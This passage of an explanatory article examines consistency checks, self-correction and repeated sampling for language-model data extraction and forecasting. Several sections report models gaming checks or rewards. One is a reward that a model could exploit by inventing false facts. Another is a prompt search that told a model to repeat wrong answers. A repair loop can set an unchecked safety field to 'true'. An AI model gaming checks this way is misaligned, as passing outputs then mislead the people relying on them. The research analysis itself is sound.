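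No program checks the rules in this study. The model gets the report, its current values, relevant medical guidance and examples of contradictions, and it has to find and correct any inconsistencies itself. The process ends when the values stop changing or after a fixed number of rounds. Huang and colleagues tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
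| Colorectal cancer, 217 reports | Llama 3.3 70B | F-score, 8 category fields | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Same | Same | Share correct, 4 numeric fields | 0.806 | 0.895 |
| Ewing sarcoma (a bone cancer), 200 reports | GPT-5.1 | Accuracy of the staining pattern | 0.870 | 0.927 |
| Lung cancer, 100 reports | Llama 3.3 | Accuracy of the tumour stage | 0.680 | 0.833 |

The gains are large, but the design can't separate the effect of checking for contradictions from the effect of a second reading. On the colorectal reports, the baseline asked the model about one field at a time. The revision prompt showed the model its values for all the fields together, gave hints for the field that was hardest for the model, and asked it to compare every value with the report again. There was no comparison group in which the model reread the reports without instructions about contradictions.

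About 90% of the improvement on the colorectal reports came in the first round of revision. This may be a one-off benefit from rereading the report with all the fields in view, although one round of consistency checking could have the same effect. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes avoid contradictions by writing all the fields in one pass. A baseline that did this might have started well above 0.828.

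One of the colorectal cases suggests that both effects were at work:

| Field | First answer | After revision | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to distal margin | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Distance to radial margin | 0.5 cm | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Distance to closest margin | 0.5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Margin status | no cancer at margins | cancer at margin | cancer at margin |
| Tumour site | caecum | caecum | ascending colon |

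The closest margin can't be farther away than the distal margin, so the first record contradicts itself, and a one-line program would have flagged it. The wrong radial distance of 0.5 cm doesn't conflict with the other distances, so the model probably corrected it by rereading the report. The revised record still has the wrong tumour site.

The Ewing sarcoma result also suggests that the second look helped raise accuracy. Accuracy rose by almost six points even though the output is a single label for how a protein appears under the microscope, which has few other fields to contradict.

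The improvement in lung cancer staging is the most likely to have come from making fields consistent. A published table gives the stage from three other fields: the extent of the main tumour (T), the spread to lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). The published percentages fit a total of 78 reports with a stage that could be scored, with the model getting the stage right in 53 before revision and 65 after. The number of correct stages rose by 12, but correct T values rose by only 4 and correct N values by only 6, so some of the new correct stages probably came from making the stage agree with the other three fields. A program could do this by looking up the stage in the table.

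After ten rounds of revision, 24 of the 217 colorectal cases were still switching between values, usually for a single field. The average F-score therefore alternated between 0.911, which is the headline figure, and 0.906. A company without an answer key wouldn't know which round to choose. This is a mild case of a more general problem with self-correction. Earlier research cited in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) traced its gains to "oracle stopping signals", meaning that the experimenters used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

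### Can models find contradictions themselves?

Huang and colleagues rely on the model to detect contradictions, but they don't report how many it found or missed. Sun also tried using a model to detect broken rules, while preparing training examples. In 20 documents, a program found 10 broken rules, and the "teacher" model found only one of them. When given the program's list, the model recorded 386 of 392 broken rules in a larger set of documents. The 20-document test is very small and concerns missing facts rather than strict contradictions, but it suggests that detecting the problem was much harder for the model than describing it.

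Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, studied strict contradictions directly. Their task is to decide whether all the statements in a set can be true together. For example:

- The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- It doesn't arrive at 8.
- It doesn't arrive at 9.

These three statements contradict each other only when taken together, since any two of them are compatible. Breaking the sum rule on an invoice likewise takes three amounts. A method that compares statements two at a time should miss such cases, and in the experiments it did worse than giving the model the whole set.

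Song and colleagues built two test collections. One contains questions and answers about objects, such as a desk that is both brown and pink, and the other contains sentences with logical connections like those in the train example. The table shows macro-F1, an average of the F-scores for consistent and inconsistent sets:

| Checker | Questions about objects | Logical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.926 | 0.710 |
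| o3-mini | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| Small network trained on both | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| Small network trained only on the other collection | 0.508 | 0.432 |

Song and colleagues' small network matched or beat the language models on the types of contradiction it had seen in training, but it was useless on the type it had not seen. GPT-4o had trouble with contradictions in longer lists. When the researchers combined one inconsistent set of questions with three consistent ones, GPT-4o classified only 29% of the combinations correctly. A record with dozens of fields might cause similar trouble.

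GPT-4o did even worse when checking its own answers. Song and colleagues asked it related cause-and-effect questions in separate queries, such as whether carbon dioxide increases or decreases the number of polar bears. A program found that 48.9% of the resulting sets of answers were inconsistent. GPT-4o detected only 39.2% of these, compared with 54.8% for the trained network, and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the consistent sets.

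Small open models can be much worse at finding contradictions. Of 18 models with up to 9 billion parameters in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), seven found none, and only two found at least half.

The strongest current models may well do better, since o3-mini, an early reasoning model, already clearly outperformed GPT-4o on the logical sentences. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark of open models, leaves to future work the question of whether larger frontier models detect contradictions better. There is little reason to use a model to check whether three amounts add up when a program can do so exactly and with almost no compute. A model is more useful where nobody has written the rules down, or where the fields contain free text that a program can't compare.

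### What a pass is worth after repair

Repairing contradictions can leave more errors undetected even when accuracy improves. In the earlier example of 100 invoices, 20 records are wrong, and the check flags 8 of them, plus 2 correct records of invoices that don't add up. Suppose a feedback loop removes all ten contradictions. Of the 8 wrong records, 5 become right, and 3 get new values that add up but are still wrong. The 2 correct records become wrong because the model changes a figure to make the sum work. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but the number of wrong records that the check doesn't flag rises from 12 to 17.

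| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 20 | 17 |
| Flagged records | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong records without a flag | 12 | 17 |

The loop has reduced the number of errors, but every record now passes, so a pass no longer distinguishes correct records from wrong ones. The chance that an unflagged record is wrong has risen from 13% to 17%. If a clerk had corrected the ten flagged records by hand, only 12 wrong records would have remained.

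The company can avoid much of this loss by keeping the original record and its flag, so a reviewer can still see which records needed repair. It can also enforce some rules and reserve others for checking, as long as the enforced rules don't imply the reserved ones.

Shen's medical schema contains an extreme example. Two fields record whether the system has checked for allergies and drug interactions, and both must be "true" for the record to pass. If a model writes "false", the program reports an error and asks for a correction. The easiest correction is to change the word to "true", which is then no evidence that anyone has checked.

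### Training a model to be consistent

Training can weaken the signal in the same way, as it did when Hemmer and colleagues trained models on receipts that had passed the arithmetic check. Reinforcement learning can push a model toward consistency more directly. The model writes several answers, a program gives each a score called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. If consistency raises the reward, the model may learn to be accurate, or it may learn an easier way to be consistent.

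Sun trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

- 0.7 × F-score + 0.2 × consistency + 0.1 × valid format

and worked out how a model could exploit it. Suppose a document has ten true relations, none of which triggers a rule, and the program gives a consistency of 0 when no rule applies. A perfect list then earns 0.7 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the model invents a marriage and lists it in both directions, the F-score drops to 0.909, but the symmetry rule now applies and holds, so consistency rises to 1. The reward increases to 0.936, and the model earns more by adding two false facts. Giving a consistency of 1 when no rule applies would create the opposite problem, because the model could earn 0.2 by leaving out facts that trigger rules. Sun's solution was to drop the consistency term for such lists and rescale the other two, which gives the perfect list a reward of 1.

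With this correction, training raised the F-score on DocRED from 0.407 to 0.431, but when scored against Re-DocRED, it fell slightly, from 0.339 to 0.334. After training, the model returned 18% fewer facts, and about a fifth of those it dropped were true relations missing from the DocRED answer key. On DWIE, the F-score rose from 0.721 to 0.740, but consistency fell from 0.909 to 0.900, so the consistency reward probably didn't cause the gain.

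Before reinforcement learning, Sun also trained versions of the model on worked examples. The version that learned to write out its reasoning and a consistency check scored 0.538 on DWIE. The version that learned only to list the relations scored 0.721, and its lists were more consistent.

Other experiments show that rewards can diverge widely from accuracy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for the format of its answers about charts increased its reward 4.7-fold but its accuracy only 1.1-fold. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) rewarded agreement with an earlier answer. An automatic prompt search produced a prompt that instructs the model to repeat the earlier answer even if it is wrong. This prompt scored 0.86 on the reward but 0.40 on the true objective. The experimenters had encouraged the search to exploit the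 reward, so the example shows that this behavior is possible but not how often it usually occurs.

*CLARity* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that rewarding consistent reasoning can teach a model specialist knowledge. It uses another language model to judge consistency. The paper warns that very small judges miss inconsistencies, which the trained model can then exploit. A program that checks sums would catch a wrong sum, but it would still reward an output with three wrong amounts if the arithmetic was correct.

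*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. It recommends giving such secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. A model that reads invoices, for example, would earn the reward for a matching sum only if the amounts were also right. This requires an answer key for every training example.

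## Agreement across repeated and separately asked questions

No rule covers the supplier's name on an invoice, so a contradiction check can't show whether a model has read it correctly. But the company can look for errors without a rule by having the model read the invoice five times. If it returns three different names, at least two of the readings are wrong.

Repeated-sample agreement compares one field across several records of the same item, whereas a contradiction check compares several fields within one record. Answers can differ between samples because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so five identical answers are very weak evidence that the answer is correct. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how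 well language models evaluate trust, found that temperature affected how often five runs gave identical outputs but had no clear correlation with accuracy.

### Three ways to use repeated answers

The simplest method is to take a vote, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed:

1. The model gets a few worked examples that show the reasoning before the answer, and then the question.
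2. It answers the question 40 times, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary.
3. A program ignores the reasoning and picks the most common final answer.

In one question, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model's first answer for the distance between the stops was 40 miles, but further samples gave the correct answer, 25. On a collection of school mathematics problems, choosing the most common answer among several samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer was also highly correlated with accuracy, so low agreement is a useful sign of a possible error. Five or ten samples usually give most of the gain.

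Voting requires answers that a program can count, which rules out free text. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write one passage about a person or topic at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. In one of the method's five versions, a language model then judged whether each of the 20 passages supported a given sentence of the first, and the sentence's score was the share that didn't. The method detected errors better than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words. However, people had judged 73% of the 1,908 test sentences at least partly wrong, so even flagging sentences at random would have had a precision of 73%.

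The third method, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. In the simpler of their two versions, the score depends only on the share p of the answers in each group:

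- entropy = − sum of p × log₂ p over all groups

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. Farquhar and colleagues measured how well it detects errors by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. The grouping can also fail. In one case, "1 October 1998" and "1998" ended up in different groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

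### Five samples of one invoice

Suppose a model reads the same invoice five times and agrees with itself on everything except the tax:

| Sample | Net amount | Tax rate | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 20% | 204 | 1,440 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 20% | 240 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 20% | 204 | 1,440 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 20% | 204 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 20% | 240 | 1,440 |

The entropy of the tax is 0.97, and that of every other field is zero, so the tax is the field to check. Applying the sum rule to the first sample alone reveals an error but doesn't show which of three amounts is wrong. But a vote would choose the wrong tax, 204, by three to two, while only 240 satisfies the sum rule. If all five samples had given 204, only the sum rule would have revealed the error.

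Voting on each field separately can even create a contradiction that none of the samples contains. Suppose three samples answer the earlier question about the two film directors as follows:

| | Ashby | Ippolito | Same nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | American | American | true |
| Sample 2 | Italian | Italian | true |
| Sample 3 | American | Italian | false |
| Vote on each field | American | Italian | true |

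The result of the vote is inconsistent even though every sample is consistent. It is therefore safer to run the rules again after the vote, or to choose among whole records, as Hemmer and colleagues did with receipts.

The main advantage of agreement is that it applies to every field, including names and descriptions that no rule covers. The main drawback is that five readings take roughly five times as much computation as one. Checking agreement also requires a way to decide when two values are the same, which is easy for a tax amount but harder for an address.

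### Comparing whole records

A developer choosing between models may want a single number for how much a model's records vary. Counting identical outputs is too strict, because two records can list the same fields in a different order. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, propose a measure called semantic tree edit distance, or STED. It treats a record as a tree in which objects and lists are the branches and single values are the leaves. At each level, a program pairs up the parts of the two trees in the way that gives the lowest total cost, whatever their order. Numbers must match exactly, but names and text only need a similar meaning, so "user_name" matches "userName". Then, at each level,

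- similarity = 1 − (cost of the pairs + 0.1 × difference in number of parts) / larger number of parts

with zero as the minimum. If a wrong amount counts as one full mismatch, two invoice records with six fields that differ only in the tax have a similarity of 5/6, or 0.83.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested STED on 75 records that they had altered in known ways. The average similarity was 0.981 when they paraphrased the values and 0.954 when they changed the meaning. This difference is small, although it matters most for finding errors, and no record with a changed meaning scored below 0.83. When they moved fields into a nested group without changing any values, the similarity dropped to zero. STED is therefore much more sensitive to a changed format, which can crash a program, than to a changed fact.

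The next step is to combine the comparisons among several outputs. The article first describes this as the average similarity over all pairs, but the formula it gives for the final score is

- consistency = (1 / (1 + 2σ/σₘₐₓ))²⁰

where σ is the standard deviation of the similarities and σₘₐₓ is the largest value it could have. This formula measures how much the similarities vary, regardless of how high they are. Applied to all pairs of five invoice records, it gives strange results:

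| Tax in the five samples | Average similarity | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three of one value, two of another | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Five different values | 0.83 | 1.00 |

In one study, six models each filled in every record ten times at each of nine temperatures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average scores, 0.999 for structure and 0.495 for content. The researchers didn't measure how many of the values were correct. Under the published formula, five records with five different taxes get a perfect score because every pair is equally dissimilar. Unless the software differs from that formula, this makes the study's ranking of models hard to interpret.

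*Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a competing measure, notes that STED always ignores the order of lists and has no settings for individual fields, so a developer can't give a difference in the total more weight than a difference in a comment. For invoices with a fixed schema, reporting the agreement on each field is probably more useful.

### Linked questions asked separately

One can also check an answer by asking a different question whose answer must be consistent with it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. For example, the probability that Argentina wins the World Cup can't be higher than the probability that it survives the group stage. This works like checking for contradictions within a record, except that each value comes from a separate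 query.

One of their tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring 200,000 such positions changed its rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures in such tests only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. So even a very strong system can make errors that a beginner could detect, although they are rare.

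In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to release suspects on bail. Fluri and colleagues then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

In the third test, Fluri and colleagues asked language models to forecast events. When GPT-4 answered several paraphrases of one question, its probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points for 12.5% of the questions. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers also asked the identical question four times. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of these large differences. Repeating one wording would therefore have missed most of the inconsistencies that rewording revealed.

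### Forecasts that have to fit together

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so they can show whether inconsistency predicts error. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, collected questions about events from May to August 2024. They knew the outcomes, but the events were too recent to be in the models' training data. A language model combined the questions into groups whose probabilities should follow one of ten rules. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance that both happen. The forecasters were eight language models with and without written reasoning, and they answered each question in a separate query.

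Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much money it could cost. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance and will trade at those odds. Somebody can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each that pay a dollar if the candidate wins. Only one candidate can win, so the seller collects $1.20, pays out at most $1 and is certain to make a profit. The study uses a more elaborate market. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

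- profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, this gives 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a violation. For 89% and 1%, it gives 0.057. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the error matters more when one event is forecast to be almost impossible.

Violations were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, exceeded the threshold for more than half of the pairs of opposite events. To relate inconsistency to accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and lower is better. The table shows the correlation across forecasters between their average profit measure and their Brier score:

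| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B if A happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well consistency predicts accuracy depends heavily on the rule being checked. On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about opposite events were, if anything, less accurate. Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities was a much better predictor, perhaps because that rule is hard to satisfy without some understanding of how the events are related.

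The high correlations should be read cautiously because they come from a small number of forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. Part of the effect is that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they don't show whether a particular inconsistent forecast is worse than a consistent one. A company could perhaps use a consistency measure to choose between models, but would need other evidence before using it to choose which answers to review.

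Making the forecasts consistent did not reliably improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini several linked questions and replaces the answers with the consistent set that would earn the guaranteed profit. For example, it changes 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the new forecast is worse than the old one. The program reduced violations of the rules it enforced, but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve the Brier score. A forecaster can also satisfy several rules by answering 50% to everything. Sun's relation lists likewise reached perfect consistency with almost no change in accuracy.

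### One pass or separate questions

These experiments put each question in a separate query, whereas most extraction systems fill in the whole record at once. Filling in the record at once may hide errors, because the fields a language model has already written can influence the later ones. Suppose the model takes the net amount (1,000) and tax (200) from the subtotal on the first page of the two-page invoice. It might then write 1,200 as the total because that matches their sum, even though the second page shows 1,440. The record then breaks no rule. With a separate query for the total, the earlier mistake can't influence the answer, so the model is more likely to return 1,440, in which case the sum rule flags the record.

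Separate queries should lower the correlation between errors in the earlier two-field calculation, which raises the check's recall. They can't lower it to zero, because the same model still reads the same page. If a smudge makes the tax look like 204, the model will probably read it as 204 in every query.

However, separate queries require the model to process the document once for each field, and the model loses context that might have prevented a mistake. If it is asked only for "the date", for instance, it can more easily confuse the invoice date with the due date. Huang and colleagues' model did better on cancer reports after it saw all its values together, though rereading the report may also have helped. Some of the additional contradictions could therefore come from errors that a single pass would have avoided.

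An experiment by Fluri and colleagues comes close to a direct comparison. GPT-4 first forecast each event by itself. In a second version, the prompt told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often its answers broke each rule by a wide margin:

| GPT-4's method | Event and its opposite | Paraphrases | Conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
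| Question and its opposite together | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

Answering the questions together removed nearly three quarters of the contradictions between opposite events, but the other two rates rose somewhat. The improvement was limited to the rule visible to the model. The outcomes weren't known, so the experiment can't show whether the model corrected its errors or merely made them consistent. The same comparison on invoices with an answer key would show which happened, if it counted both errors and contradictions under each method.

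A system can also keep the single pass and use separate questions only for checking. Farquhar and colleagues did this with short biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They extracted 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times without seeing the biography, and they calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. For an invoice, a company could extract the full record once, then ask again only about the fields where an error would be expensive.

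### Does agreement add anything to confidence?

Many models already give a probability for each answer, at no extra cost. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether agreement improves on this for image classifiers. They altered each picture in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, blurring it or adding a little noise. Their consistency score combines how often the classifier kept its label with how little its confidence changed. They compared this with the classifier's confidence in its answer for the original picture:

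| Classifiers | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Older image networks, mostly trained on other pictures | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Newer networks (transformers), also trained on other pictures | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on the test's type of picture | 0.920 | 0.904 |

Consistency detected errors less well than confidence in every group, and for the older networks it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It would have been most useful for predictions with at least 90% confidence, but among these, the rate at which the label stayed the same after the changes identified errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.508). Adding this measure to a statistical model that already used confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

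The explanation starts with the margin, which is the top label's lead over the next one in the classifier's scores before they are converted to probabilities. If "cat" has a score of 5.0 and "dog" 4.6, the margin is 0.4. An altered picture can change the label to "dog" only if the two scores move by a combined 0.4 or more. Whether the label changes depends on the margin, which is known from the original picture, and on how far the scores move. Kalita and Singh found that among pictures with similar margins, the scores moved about as far for correct labels as for wrong ones, so the altered pictures added almost no new information.

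Consistency did help when something had distorted the confidence. On pictures with heavy noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. When an attacker had changed the pictures slightly to make the classifier confident in a wrong label, consistency distinguished attacked from normal pictures with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but few of those attacks still changed the label. In tests that combined consistency with confidence, the benefit on noisy pictures nearly disappeared unless the researchers had labelled examples of similar noise.

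These results don't apply directly to language models, where Farquhar and colleagues found that agreement in meaning worked better than word probabilities. A free-text answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. An amount on an invoice has only one or two usual forms, so comparing meanings helps less. If the model gives 240 a probability of 60% in the tax field, about 60% of samples at a temperature of 1 will contain 240, so repeated sampling only estimates a probability that the software may already have. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning can differ between samples, or when the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

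Training a model to state its confidence may not provide an independent signal either. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But on topics unlike those in training, stated confidence correlated more strongly with how concentrated a model's answers were than with their accuracy. For one model on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. That model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

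## Why a record can be consistent and wrong

Repeating a question doesn't reveal a mistake if the model reliably chooses the same wrong option. Similarly, comparing the fields of a record doesn't reveal errors that are consistent with each other. In the receipt experiment, 14 of every 100 records were wrong but still passed the arithmetic check. The earlier two-field calculation showed that correlated errors can satisfy a rule, but it assumed the correlation rather than explaining it. On a real invoice, the correlation can arise in several ways.

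### Coherent errors on an invoice

One misreading can affect several fields. Suppose an American invoice is dated 03/02/2026 and due 04/02/2026, meaning 2 March and 2 April. A model that assumes the day comes first returns 3 February and 4 February. Both dates are wrong, but the due date still comes after the invoice date, so the record passes a check of their order.

A model may also calculate a value instead of reading it. Suppose it misreads the net amount of 1,200 as 1,300. If it copies the tax and the total from the page, it returns 240 and 1,440, and the sum rule flags the record. If it calculates them from the misread net amount, it returns 260 and 1,560, which satisfy every rule about the amounts.

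Sometimes the model copies the values correctly but from the wrong document. A supplier may send several documents in one file, and the model may read last month's invoice instead of this month's. The record still satisfies the consistency rules because last month's invoice added up too.

Any plausible value will pass in a field that no rule covers. If a stamp hides the invoice number, the model may make one up in the usual format, especially if the schema requires the field and doesn't allow an empty value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the way developers train language models would produce plausible falsehoods even if the training data contained no errors. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give a date only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so repeated sampling would have exposed the guess.

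Repeated sampling doesn't help detect an error if every answer depends on the same wrong assumption. Suppose an invoice states only a total of 1,320 including tax, and the goods carry a reduced rate of 10%. The net amount is then 1,200 and the tax 120. A model that uses a 20% rate returns 1,100 and 220, which also add up to 1,320. It will probably do so every time, even with separate queries for the net amount and the tax, because both answers depend on the same wrong rate.

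### How earlier fields affect later ones

Because a language model writes a record one token at a time, each field can depend on the earlier ones as well as on the page. For the amounts on the invoice,

- P(record) = P(net | page) × P(rate | page, net) × P(tax | page, net, rate) × P(total | page, net, rate, tax)

where the vertical line means "given". If the model ignored its earlier fields, each factor would depend only on the page. But in the text that language models learn from, totals usually match the amounts above them, so a matching total can get a high probability whatever the page shows.

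Suppose a model misreads the net amount on 100 of 1,000 invoices. On 70 of those it calculates the tax and total from the wrong figure, and on the other 30 it copies them from the page. The sum rule flags only those 30, so its recall is 30%. A newer model misreads only 50 net amounts but calculates the tax and total on 45 of those invoices. The number of flags drops from 30 to 5, although the number of errors has only halved.

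The order of the fields also matters. If the schema lists the total first, the model has to find it on the page before writing any other amount, so a misread net amount is more likely to contradict it. But the model may then choose a net amount that fits a misread total. Putting the most legible amounts first probably helps.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that early chatbots gave false explanations to support wrong answers they had already given. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before explaining. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. Asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own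 false explanations in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These percentages may overstate the models' ability to recognize their errors, because the correct reply to the follow-up questions in the paper's examples is always "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well.

Some of these answers would have failed a consistency check if the models had written them as records. The product of 13 and 745 is 9,685, so a program that multiplied the factors would find a contradiction. But GPT-4 also said that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale, who went to Bowdoin College. That answer is wrong but doesn't contradict itself. An early mistake leads to a coherent error only if the model can find other values that fit it. No factors fit a prime number, but an invoice total that matches an earlier mistake is easy to calculate, so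 invoices are probably more like the senator question.

Raising the temperature made little difference in this experiment. Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped much more. It eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Newer models often reason before they answer, but developers can switch this off to save time and money, and then the model again commits to the first amount in the record without reasoning first.

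### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a "self-consistent error" if all the others meant the same thing, and as "inconsistent" if at least one differed in meaning.

The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science questions (SciQ) and trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. For example, if a small model makes 900 inconsistent errors and 300 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 300 of each, the share that repeated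 sampling can't detect rises from 25% to 50%.

Tan and colleagues then compared several error detectors on both types by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a right one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0, and two right ones score 0.4 and 0. Of the four pairs, the wrong answer scores higher in two and ties in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

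| Detector | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance follows almost directly from its definition, because the researchers had selected errors whose meaning didn't vary across samples. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because some right answers do vary and so have higher entropy than the repeated errors. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples but still did much worse on repeated errors.

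The researchers proposed the second probe as a solution. They fed the first model's answer to another model and trained a probe on that model's internal activity to recognise errors. They expected this to work because the models seldom shared these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same one on only 9.6%. On the rest, Llama may have been right, given a different wrong answer, or varied between samples.

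Much of the improvement may also come from using a better model rather than a different one. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, its probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on repeated errors. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.88, but the best combination gave Llama 85% of the weight. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave the smaller model's probe no weight. The probes also need labelled answers for training.

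A later experiment suggests that repeated errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who each had OpenAI models answer questions 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the results. Of those high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often but was slightly more accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned before answering, the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

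Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of an option in the list. A model that reads invoices could have a similar bias, such as taking the first date on the page as the invoice date. It would then make the same mistake on every run without any false belief about the invoice.

These studies test single answers, so they don't show that contradiction checks miss the same errors. The sum rule can still catch a tax that the model misreads in every sample. Conversely, a coherent error may vary from one run to the next. Here is what one would expect for the errors on the invoice, judging by how each arises:

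| Cause of the coherent error | Reading the whole invoice again | Asking for each field separately |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date format | probably repeats the error | probably repeats the error |
| Total calculated from a misread net amount | varies if the misreading does | may reveal a contradiction |
| Wrong document in the file | may return the other invoice | may mix the two invoices and reveal a contradiction |
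| Made-up invoice number | often gives a different number | often gives a different number |
| Mistaken belief about the tax rate | probably repeats the error | probably repeats the error |

### Do different models share the same errors?

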